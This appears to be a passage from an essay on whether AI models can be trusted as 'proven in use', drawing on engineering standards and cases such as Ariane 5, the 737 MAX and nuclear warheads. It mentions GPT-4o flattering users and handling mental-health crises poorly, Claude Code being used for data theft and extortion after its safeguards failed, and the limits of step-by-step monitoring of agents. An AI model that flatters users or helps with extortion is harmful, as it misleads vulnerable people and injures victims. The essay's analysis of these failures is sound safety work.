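Braking is a good fallback because a stopped car is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the 777's fallback is a complete second flight controller. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may leave the patient bleeding. In breast screening, no simple program can find a tumour that a complex one missed, so the fallback has to be a radiologist, who can also make mistakes.

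Other harms are hard for a safeguard to detect. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simple filter can block the names of certain poisons, but it would miss a diet plan that is dangerous for a reader with kidney disease. A second language model could catch more of these cases, perhaps by reading the chatbot's written reasoning, but that would make the safeguard a complex system too.

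AI agents that do office work have a related difficulty. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that runtime monitoring is the only method in its field that companies have demonstrably adopted, but it gives guarantees only for the next step or the next few. In one study of agents that handle transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the whole task safe. Checking one step at a time is enough for the car because its stopping distance, v²/2b, accounts for everything that could happen afterwards. Nobody has such a formula for an agent that sends emails and moves money, and the agent often can't take back an email it has sent.

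Even a safeguard with a clear limit can measure the wrong thing. A morphine pump can restrict how much liquid a patient receives in an hour, however often the patient presses the button. If a nurse loads a solution ten times too strong, the patient can receive ten times the intended dose without the pump exceeding its limit.

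## Which AI design counts as proven, and how far its record carries over

Every safety record comes from particular conditions. If nurses have always loaded a morphine pump with the normal solution, years of safe use are little evidence that it would be safe with one ten times too strong. With AI, it can be hard even to decide which design has the better record.

In 1949, the American design that the Soviets had copied was both the more tested and the better understood of their options, so it was clearly the proven one. The Americans had exploded bombs of that design four times, and KB-11 had spent three years redoing the calculations and testing the parts. In AI, the most heavily used systems are often among the hardest to understand, and some of the easiest to understand have hardly been used.

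### Tested designs and understood designs

Here is a rough placing of five systems that have already come up:

| | People can largely explain it | People mostly can't explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial record | TCAS, which warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft | Ordinary transformer language models; AIFS, the European weather model |
| Little or no record | OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers | COCONUT, which reasons without writing its steps down |

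Airliners have carried TCAS, with its handwritten rules, for decades. Hundreds of millions of people use ordinary language models, and forecasters can check AIFS against the weather every day, but nobody can follow how either produces most of its outputs. Researchers have traced small circuits in the weight-sparse models, but those models have done little beyond simple exercises on computer code. COCONUT has only a few good test results.

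A hospital that wants a "proven" model to summarise patients' notes has two choices that both sound cautious, because "proven" can mean widely used or well understood. If it means widely used, the hospital should buy an ordinary transformer, but if it means well understood, the hospital should wait for someone to build a weight-sparse model that can do the job, perhaps with hundreds of times as much computation.

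Wide use also depends on what sells. OpenAI used recurrent depth in Astra, and a popular model can get more use in a month than a research model gets in its lifetime. If other companies copied the technique, looped transformers could soon be the most used design. Anyone who equates "proven" with "widely used" would then have to prefer them to models that write down more of their reasoning. People would know more about the common faults of looped transformers by then, but the models would be no easier to inspect.

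Another problem with calling "the transformer" proven is that two transformers with the same architecture may behave differently because their weights differ, whereas two bombs built from the same drawings and materials should behave in much the same way. The success of earlier transformers is good evidence that developers can train another useful one, but much weaker evidence that a particular new model will give safe advice about drug doses.

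A developer can copy a finished model exactly, including its weights, whereas KB-11 could not copy the American bomb exactly. Design conservatism could therefore in principle suit AI very well, if people kept using the same model for the same job.

### What "proven in use" requires

Safety engineers already have rules for relying on a part's track record. The main international standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 (the least demanding) to SIL 4. Engineers normally have to develop a part according to the standard, but if they didn't, a company can sometimes argue from the part's history that it is "proven in use".

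According to the standard-setters' explanation, which the control-equipment maker Omron reproduces on its website, the part's earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close enough. If they differ in any way, a company relying on that record must show by analysis and testing that hidden design faults are still unlikely enough. It also needs enough failure data to support the failure rate it claims. Even with a good history, the company must still calculate the rate of random hardware faults and decide what the system should do when it detects one.

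The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls these requirements "very demanding". At a minimum, users need records of the hours in use and of every revision to the device's built-in software, as well as a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. For existing software, an IEC specification (2016) covers proven-in-use claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, also has a proven-in-use argument, which ISO (2018) lists among the supporting processes. The worked example in ISO's guide (2012) includes a step for analysing changes.

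The reason for insisting on similar conditions is clearest with software, which doesn't wear out. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, treat a program as a fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs. A fault is there from the start and causes nothing until the right input arrives. If N is the set of inputs on which the program fails, and P(x) is the probability of input x, the probability of failure on each use is

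q = Σ P(x), summed over every x in N

The program determines N, and its surroundings determine P. Suppose two hospitals run identical copies of a program that fails on one kind of input. That kind makes up one in a million uses at the first hospital and one in a hundred at the second. Over 30,000 uses, the first hospital could easily see no failures, while the second should expect about 300.

(Real programs also depend on what happened earlier, so each x should strictly be a whole history of inputs.)

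Schäbe and Braband show that a program's failures follow a Poisson process if it has many rare, independent faults and its surroundings trigger them at random and at a steady rate. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. Most claims based on hours of use assume this model, which no longer holds if the surroundings change significantly or someone changes the program. They conclude that engineers should usually treat a program as a different component after a bug fix.

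By their account, a SIL 1 claim also needs 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, enough under the earlier 3/n rule to support a rate of one such failure in 100,000 hours. SIL 4 requires about one in 100 million, so the same method would need 300 million hours. A railway standard recommends only a million hours of operation at SIL 3 and SIL 4, alongside safety analysis and detailed records. Those hours alone would be 1/300 of what a SIL 4 claim needs by this method.

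Companies have tried to rely on much less formal arguments. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls reviewing one for the US nuclear regulator, in which a company said its software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without failing. One copy running continuously for 50 years would accumulate about 438,000 hours, enough for SIL 1. Many copies could have accumulated far more, but those hours would count only if the copies were identical and someone had noticed every failure.

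The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, shows that operating conditions can change even when a machine stays in the same place. It gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One fault appeared only when the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice, so the machine became more dangerous as its operators gained skill. Schäbe and Braband generously credit it with 50,000 hours without failure before the first incident, a sixth of what SIL 1 would have required.

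### What the standards make of AI

Machine learning fits these rules badly. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) includes "proven in use" among five ways of bringing it into line with functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. The proven-in-use argument requires exactly the same compiled program on the same chip, so the developer can't improve the model by retraining it. Engineers also can't trace in detail what retraining has changed, so they have to revalidate the whole system each time. With ordinary software, a programmer who changes one function can often work out which other parts depend on it.

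The main international guidance is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes extending the statistics behind "proven in use" software to AI as "a relatively novel approach". Testers can put a confidence limit on a model's error rate for a given mix of inputs, but only if the test data are similar enough to the inputs the model receives in service. ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests giving rare, high-impact events more weight in the tests than their frequency would justify.

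It also explains why repairing a model is harder than repairing a machine. Adding training examples to deal with one hazard may weaken the model's protection against another, and developers can't test each protection separately. The report therefore recommends that developers plan for changes before the system enters service. Depending on the effect of a change, they may have to revalidate the whole system.

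The guidance describes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs come to differ from the training data, for example because of a new sensor or a change of season. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, if a factory speeds up a machine, a worker two metres away may no longer be at a safe distance, even though the camera image is identical.

Engineers benefit from using mature technology even without a formal proven-in-use claim. According to the report, experience makes risks easier to find and assess, but people can also become less alert to them.

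Committees are still drafting the requirements that will go beyond this guidance, in a planned specification called ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the specification's first part as a set of requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples and was a committee draft in April 2026.

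### Ariane 5

One well-documented failure of a reused design happened on 4 June 1996, when Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) attributes the failure to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The software ran in the units that measured the rocket's position and movement, and part of it aligned those units before launch. On Ariane 4 this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped at the last moment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed that people had thought it "not wise to make changes in software which worked well".

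Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value the program had room for. The program treated this as a hardware fault and shut its computer down. A backup unit should then have taken over, but it ran the same software and had shut down about a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's error report as flight data and swivelled the engines to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke apart.

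The programmers knew that seven variables might cause an error of this kind. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, after reasoning that those three couldn't get too large or had a wide safety margin. They were right about Ariane 4. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

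Engineers tested the hardware rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 would need. But for the full flight simulations they replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units fully qualified already. The Board accepted the reasons as technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in relying on separate tests or earlier use on Ariane 4. When investigators later ran the software with the real flight data, they reproduced the failure.

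More flights of Ariane 4 would not have helped, because the software was certain to fail on Ariane 5's trajectory. Schäbe and Braband note that Ariane 4 had flown 116 times by 2003, and its three losses had other causes. That record would put the 95% upper bound on the software's failure rate at about 2.5% per flight, but only on Ariane 4.

Caution contributed to the failure in this case. The safest change would have been to switch off the alignment program at lift-off, but the project left it running, partly because it had a good record. The Board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until accepted methods show it to be correct, whereas it found that the programme had taken the opposite view.

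### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had much less in common with earlier 737s than its name suggests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate. The MAX was the twelfth derivative model of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and the original had been flying for about fifty years.

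The MAX's engines were larger than the previous model's and sat higher. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. In its final report, quoted by ASIS International, the committee called two crashes of a new derivative model within five months "extraordinary" given the progress in aviation safety.

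Most of the 737's record was irrelevant to MCAS, because older 737s didn't have it. Pilots' decades of experience with 737s were less relevant too, because MCAS had changed what they might have to handle. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists faulty assumptions among five main causes, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots who were unfamiliar with MCAS.

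JURIST also reports that Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines if pilots needed simulator training to fly it. Boeing therefore had a large financial reason to find the MAX similar to earlier 737s, and that similarity was supposed to be evidence that less training would be safe.

The crashes had other causes besides the derivative certificate. When the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure announced its report, which its Democratic majority's staff wrote, it also blamed a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". A regulator could have examined MCAS thoroughly under an amended certificate, but the certificate made it easier to regard the new software as a small addition to a familiar aircraft.

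### Medical devices that resemble older ones

American medical regulation relies on resemblance more openly. For most moderate-risk devices, a company can ask the Food and Drug Administration, without running a clinical trial, to clear the device as "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared because it resembled an older device.

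In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee reviewed this system at the agency's request and concluded that clearance does not establish that a device is safe or effective. Many of the original predicates were on sale before the law required such evidence, so a new device could match one perfectly without anyone having tested either. The committee recommended replacing the system, but the agency kept it.

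Small differences can also add up. If each generation may differ from the last by an amount d, then after ten steps a design can differ from the original by 10d, even though every comparison looked reasonable. One example is DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal rubbing on metal, whose ancestry researchers later traced through 95 earlier devices. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide and an unusually large share had needed replacing.

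Recall figures are weaker evidence against clearance by resemblance than people often suggest. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen counted 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a risk of serious harm or death. Companies had brought 80 of the recalled devices (71%) to market by resemblance and 21 (19%) through the agency's stricter approval process. The count shows that resemblance often lets dangerous devices through. But because far more devices enter the market by resemblance than by approval, it can't show that a cleared device is more likely to be dangerous than an approved one.

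Most AI devices in America have also entered this way. In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 of them and found that 60 had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many recalls are for fairly minor faults, and a widely sold device has more chances to reveal one. Still, the early timing suggests that companies were finding problems in use that a trial might have found first.

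### Applying the test to an AI model

A proven-in-use argument for an AI model would have to show that it is the same model, in similar conditions, with its failures known.

Most commercial language models change often. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Automated tests and a trial with a sample of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, but by then a very large number of people had been using a model that behaved differently from the old one under the same name.

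An update can make a model better on average and still make it fail on cases it used to get right. Say the old model gets 9,000 out of 10,000 cases right and the new one gets 9,300. The new one might have corrected 700 old mistakes and introduced 400 new ones. Doctors who had learned where the old model went wrong would have no warning about those 400.

Even identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computer systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although the company hadn't set out to change the models. One sent requests to the wrong kind of server and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another involved the software that prepared the model for one type of chip. Anthropic's regular tests didn't detect the decline that users were reporting. Morikawa and Matsubara's demand for the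 same program and the same chip would have been justified here.

Conditions differ between hospitals. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its widely used American model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When doctors at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays, they measured 0.63 and found that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (Wong et al., 2021). Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, but that made little practical difference to a hospital that had bought the model because others used it.

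Users also change as they gain experience with a model, just as the Therac-25's operators changed with practice. Radiologists who come to trust an AI may look less carefully at the scans it marks as low risk. The radiologist and AI together then perform differently, even though the AI has not changed.

Schäbe and Braband require that people be able to observe every failure and that they record them all, which may be the hardest condition to meet. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was wrong. But when a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, the person may never realise it, or may recover anyway, and in either case nobody reports a failure. A million conversations without a complaint therefore fall far short of the requirement.

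Experience from copies of one model is similarly hard to count. Ten thousand hospitals running the same model will collect experience quickly, but they all share its faults, as Ariane 5's two inertial reference units did. If the hospitals treat similar patients, their experience is also weak evidence of how the model will perform on patients of another kind. Waymo needed to recall its whole fleet in November 2026, and was able to, because the cars shared their software.

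A hospital could try to preserve a model's record by refusing updates. This is feasible for a small model on the hospital's own computers, but it can be difficult with a model that another company runs and may retire. Even if the model stays the same, the hospital will buy new scanners, admit different patients and adopt new treatments, so the old record becomes less relevant each year. Updates also make the record less relevant because they change the model, so the hospital has to keep testing either way.

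### Whether a strict rule avoids these failures

Someone who favours proven designs can reply that none of these cases counts against the rule. Ariane 5 used software outside the conditions in which it had worked. MCAS had no record on older 737s. A medical predicate may never have had a good record. On this view, engineers misapplied the rule by calling something "proven" because it looked familiar.

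For Ariane 5 this is largely right. IEC 61508 requires extra analysis and testing if the conditions differ in any way, and a test with the new trajectory would have exposed the fault. Schäbe and Braband want standards to keep requirements to a minimum, provided assessors make sure companies meet them. The reply also works for MCAS, since a strict assessor would have treated the system as a new design with a new function.

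But if people decide only after an accident that the conditions were different, the rule can never be proved wrong. To avoid this, somebody has to write the conditions down beforehand. The Ariane Board thought such a declaration of limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device and would have shown that the unit didn't suit Ariane 5.

Conditions of use are much harder to write down for a neural network. The Ariane engineers could have listed a maximum horizontal speed, because they knew how the program used it. A radiologist wouldn't have thought to list the word "portable" in the corner of an X-ray, yet one network relied on it. Any two hospitals differ in thousands of ways, and without some understanding of the model, nobody can tell which differences matter. So understanding a model is useful even to people who care only about its record, because it helps them judge where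 the record still applies.

Applied strictly, the rule also stops favouring the popular model. A new version of a widely used transformer and a weight-sparse model are both unproven in a hospital that has used neither. The popular model may still be the better choice, since its makers have already found many ordinary faults, but its buyers still need to do the testing they would require of a less familiar design.

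For frequent tasks, new local evidence is fairly easy to gather. A hospital could run a fixed version of a model alongside its doctors, without acting on the model's results, and compare those results with the doctors' own, even if nobody understood the model. It could repeat the comparison after each update. A reactor operator cannot do this for very rare accidents. A record from another plant would help little unless the operator also knew why the controller had behaved well there.

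## When reliability and safety come apart

Even when a system's track record carries over to a new setting, it may show only that the system does what it was designed to do. A hospital could test an AI model on its own patients for years and learn how often the model gives the output its developers intended, but that output might still be bad for the patients.

### An accident in which nothing broke

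NASA's Mars Polar Lander was due to land on 3 December 1999, but NASA never received the signal it expected after landing. Leveson explains the loss in *Engineering a Safer World*. Sensors in the lander's legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. The sensors also gave brief false signals when the legs unfolded during descent, which was normal and expected. But the software engineers had been told that a signal meant the lander was on the ground, so their program shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air.

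The lander's legs and software both met their specifications. Leveson calls the crash a component interaction accident because it came from how working parts affected each other. The lander would have crashed in the same way with better-made legs or a more dependable program. A long record for each part wouldn't have helped either, unless someone had run the parts together.

NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) calls this only the most probable cause, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The report also describes a test that should have caught the problem. The false signals didn't show up because engineers had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, and nobody repeated the test with the right wiring. So people made mistakes, even if no part of the spacecraft failed.

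Making something more reliable can even make it more dangerous. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may be at a higher pressure when it does, and so cause more damage. If it bursts half as often and each burst does four times the damage, the expected damage doubles. In the earlier decision formula, p has gone up, but L has gone up by more.

Safety requirements can also conflict. The doors of an automated train must stay shut unless the train is at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency. Doors with a long record of staying shut between stations could still trap passengers in a fire.

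### Whose loss counts

Using a proven design made RDS-1 more likely to explode, but it didn't protect the people who lived near the test site or the workers who made its plutonium. *Studies of Health Effects from Nuclear Testing* lists the 1949 test among the four that exposed the public to the most radiation, out of 111 atmospheric events at the site. The fallout was very uneven. *External radiation dose reconstruction for settlements near the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site* estimates an average outdoor dose of 260 milligray in the village of Bodene, and less than 1 in Belokamenka, about 35 kilometres away. In three other villages near the centre of the plume, people received 95% to 99% of their lifetime external dose within a year, according to *Comparison of external dose estimates using different retrospective dosimetry methods*. The 1951 test of the improved Soviet bomb is also among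 the four, so choosing that design instead would not have made the villagers safe. Moving them away would have helped far more. The authorities evacuated three villages in 1953, although *Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout* reports that 191 people were still in one of them when the radioactive cloud arrived.

In the decision formula, L is the loss from a failure, and which design is better depends on whose loss is counted. Beria's loss perhaps included his own life, and a lighter bomb was worth little more to him than the copy. If both designs are worth the same when they succeed, the one more likely to work is better whatever the value of L. The Soviet air force would have valued the lighter bomb more. For a family in a village under the plume, most of the harm came from the test succeeding, and a failed test would probably have exposed them to less radiation.

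A hospital's interests can conflict with its patients' in a similar way. In the earlier worked example, the newer design was better than the proven one if L, the loss from a failure, was below about 2.7. If the loss to patients is 2, the newer system is better for them, by 0.96 to 0.85. But if lawsuits and bad publicity bring the hospital's own loss to 5, the older system is better for the hospital, by 0.70 to 0.36. The managers might sincerely call the older system the safe choice, though it would be safer for them and worse for the patients.

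### Always and never

Leveson's field, system safety, also began with nuclear weapons. She says in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* that aerospace engineers created it in the 1950s for America's intercontinental missiles.

American policymakers wanted weapons that were reliable, meaning they would always work if called upon, and safe, meaning they would never detonate because of an accident, a breakdown or a human mistake (Stark, 2015, *Sandia Labs documentary gives detailed history of nuclear weapons*).

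The political scientist Peter Feaver explained to a Senate committee why reliability and safety conflict. If a president lets lower-ranking officers order a nuclear strike, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused or disobedient officer might start a war. Tight controls reduce that risk but make it easier for an enemy to prevent retaliation. Feaver (2017), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, adds that people find ways around rules that make their jobs too difficult, and the commanders who imposed the rules may not know. He thinks there is no single best balance, and that leaders have to keep adjusting it.

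For a long time, some officials seem to have been less interested in whether nuclear weapons were safe than in whether they would work when needed. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes how an engineer at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, briefed military officials on safety problems. Some of the officials were hostile and thought the weapons already had "enough safety". The briefing took years to affect the weapons in service.

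The disagreement became public in 1990. In May, Energy Department officials told the Senate that safety problems had affected several types of warhead but that all were now safe. Testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this assurance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The House Armed Services Committee then asked three senior physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to investigate.

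The Drell panel found that the government would have to modify most weapons in the stockpile to meet modern safety criteria, or retire them. For some, there wasn't enough data for a credible safety analysis. *Nuclear weapon safety*, a 1991 article on this work, also lists the panel's recommendation that safety become the top priority of the American weapons programme. There was good evidence that many of these weapons would explode when ordered, but they fell short of the safety criteria because engineers had since learned how to make weapons safer.

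Ray Kidder, a physicist at one of the laboratories, reached a calmer conclusion when a House committee chairman asked him about the same problem. His *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* found that more than half the stockpile lacked some modern safety features but that this did not make it unsafe. He pointed out that the weapons had a perfect nuclear safety record over 45 years.

That record of 45 years without an accidental nuclear explosion is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the formula used earlier for a run of successes, it puts the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of such an explosion at about 6%. The true chance was probably far lower, but the evidence for that came from studying the weapons and how people handled them. A count of explosions also leaves out near misses, and Feaver says there were "far too many close calls".

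According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the government had largely resolved the panel's concerns by 1995 without a new generation of weapons, in part by retiring older ones. The group campaigns against nuclear weapons and had its own reasons to prefer retirement to replacement, but retiring a weapon does reliably prevent accidents with it.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

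A few years later, the United States government had to decide whether to replace tested warheads with new ones that were expected to be safer. It had stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and was keeping its old warheads in service by replacing parts with copies as close to the originals as possible. In 2004 it began a programme to design a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which it planned to introduce without a nuclear test.

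The main advocate of the new warhead was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons programme. Its officials worried that small differences between original and replacement parts would add up until nobody could be sure the old warheads worked. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* sets out the argument. Cold War designers wanted as much explosive power as possible for a given weight, so they worked "very close to performance cliffs", in the words of Linton Brooks, who then led the NNSA. Missiles now carried fewer warheads, so each could be heavier, and designers could use the extra weight to make warheads safer, more secure and more tolerant of small faults. They could also use fewer materials hazardous to workers.

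The tested warheads had the more ambitious designs, and the untested ones would give up some performance for a larger margin of error. Someone who prefers designs with a good record would have kept the old warheads, but someone who wants designs that don't operate near their limits might have replaced them.

Critics answered that engineers had already found the "birth defects" in the old warheads, and that a new one would have its own. If people came to doubt an untested warhead, they might demand the tests the programme was meant to avoid. There was also no military requirement for a new weapon, and savings were uncertain. The physicist Richard Garwin expected confidence in the old warheads to grow with time, because scientists were getting better at studying them. A 2006 study gave some support for this, estimating that a key component would last 85 to 100 years or more, up from the NNSA's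 earlier estimate of at least 45 to 60.

Not everyone took one of these two sides. Some people thought either approach would work, and others trusted neither and wanted to resume testing.

Barry Hannah chaired the group of officials overseeing the new warhead, but he supported refurbishing one of the Navy's old ones instead. One of his reasons was that the Navy needed the new safety and security features less than other services did, since its warheads were either under heavy guard or at sea. The number of accidents a feature prevents may depend heavily on the setting in which it is used.

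According to the physicist David Hafemeister, the NNSA had two proposals for the new warhead and chose the more conservative one, which had been tested before, over a more creative one that had not. The NNSA could therefore say that it was also relying on a test record, although the main technical dispute was how far that record covered the changes.

Congress asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, to review the plan. In 2007 JASON concluded that "certification is not yet assured", meaning that nobody could yet guarantee, without a test, that the warhead would work. JASON wanted more study of how the design might fail and said that "substantial work" remained on understanding the features meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised detonation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Panel Questions Warhead Concept Plausibility*. The new warhead's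 safety advantage was therefore also partly unproven.

The NNSA presented JASON's review as backing its scientific approach, while the two senior members of the House subcommittee that controlled the budget said it raised "serious questions". The review could not settle the larger argument because nobody had asked JASON to compare the new warhead with keeping the old ones.

The Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work* reports that the House had by then voted to remove the programme's funding, arguing that the country first needed to rethink its nuclear strategy. The NNSA had asked for $88.8 million for 2008 and received nothing. The Obama administration cancelled the programme in 2009.

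Later that year, JASON studied the old warheads and found no evidence that ageing and refurbishment had made them harder to certify. This was a good reason to keep them, but it came after the cancellation. Kristensen and Oelrich, who reported the finding for the Federation of American Scientists, warned that extreme demands for safety might still be used to justify new warheads. People can cite safety to argue for a new design as easily as for an old one, and the weapons laboratories had an interest in designing something new.

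### Dependable AI that does harm

An AI system can do a task very well even when it was given the wrong task. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. Among patients with scores high enough to be selected automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

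The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Years of accurate predictions would not have revealed the problem, because the developers measured success by cost. An interpretable model trained on the same costs would have had much the same fault, though a doctor could more easily have noticed what it was predicting. When the researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%.

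Other systems are built for a reasonable purpose but used for a bad one. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so its safeguards had failed, but Claude programmed well enough to be useful to the criminal. A less capable assistant, or one that made more mistakes, would probably have done less damage. A record of writing correct code is therefore no reason to think a system is safe when people try to misuse it.

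A company can also keep an older model in service when a safer one is available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users who were attached to the old model protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Later that month, the company reported that GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o did and gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026.

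People had used GPT-4o far more than GPT-5, but one thing they had learned from using it was that it could be dangerously agreeable. There were still reasons to bring it back. OpenAI had made the comparison between the two models itself, and suddenly removing a model that lonely people talked to every day may have hurt some of them. That harm would justify phasing the model out gradually, with a set end date, but it is a poor argument for offering it indefinitely to people who might need help in a crisis.

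### Other motives that can pass for safety

People who choose a familiar design may be trying to finish sooner or spend less. The Soviet leaders wanted a bomb quickly, and Boeing had a large financial reason to treat the 737 MAX as a familiar aircraft. Neither motive is shameful, but both can distort judgements about danger. Dulac, Marais and Leveson report in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA managers said safety came first but gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to an important launch. Employees who work reliably towards a deadline like that can make an accident more likely.

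Fear of blame is another motive. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that American malpractice law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who follows standard care is usually safe from a lawsuit, even if an AI's unusual advice would have been better for the patient. If enough doctors use AI this way, patients never benefit from a system that is more accurate than standard care.

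Established companies can also use safety arguments to keep competitors out. The American telephone company AT&T long prohibited customers from connecting other firms' equipment to its lines, arguing that it had to control everything on the network to protect the service. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission struck down the prohibition after finding that the Carterfone, a device that linked telephones to two-way radios, did not harm the network.

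Four questions help to separate these motives from safety: whose harm does the choice reduce, compared with what, on what evidence, and what would change the decision? On the first question, copying a proven bomb design mainly protected the Soviet state and the people in charge from the consequences of failure. Protecting the villagers would have required a different precaution. A hospital that rejects a new diagnostic system should likewise be able to say which patients the decision protects, not only how it protects the hospital.

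The comparison has to include every serious option. In the warhead debate, Congress asked whether a new warhead could be certified, but JASON's review did not compare it with refurbishing the old ones. After the Drell panel, retiring some weapons turned out to be a good alternative to keeping or modifying them. A hospital that compares a new AI with its old one might find that hiring another radiologist is safer than using either.

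People often use evidence about reliability to answer a question about safety, as hospitals did when they used accurate cost predictions to decide who needed care. Evidence for the newer option deserves the same scrutiny. In 2007 there was good reason to think a new warhead could be made safer, but JASON still wanted a better understanding of the features meant to make it safer.

The last question is probably the most revealing. Someone who prefers an old system on safety grounds should be able to name a result that would persuade them to replace it, such as fewer missed tumours in a trial with no increase in false alarms. Ideally, they would write this down before the trial, because people can always find a new objection afterwards. AT&T's rule failed this test because it prohibited equipment whether or not the equipment was harmful.

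### When a mixed motive is good enough

A defender of design conservatism can reply that selfish motives don't make a cautious choice wrong. The American bomb had worked, and that was a good reason to copy it, whatever Beria was afraid of. Liability law exists partly to give selfish people a reason to be careful, and an airline that maintains its aircraft only to avoid lawsuits still has well-maintained aircraft.

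This also applies to people who want something new. The weapons laboratories had an interest in designing a new warhead, but that didn't show that the old warheads would last. Good motives aren't much protection either. Doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to save lives, but a trial in heart attack survivors found that the drugs increased deaths.

It would also be unreasonable to expect anyone to care only about safety. Dulac and colleagues point out that an organisation that always put safety first would never launch a spacecraft. People can still make a good compromise if they are honest about what else they want.

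Motives still matter when outsiders can't check the evidence. If a company won't publish its test results, a regulator has to judge partly by what the company stands to gain. Motives also affect which tests people run and how soon they stop looking for problems. But the remedy is usually better evidence, and the cautious party may be partly right. Some telephone equipment could have damaged AT&T's network, for example, so in the 1970s the Federal Communications Commission set technical standards and let customers connect any company's equipment that met them.
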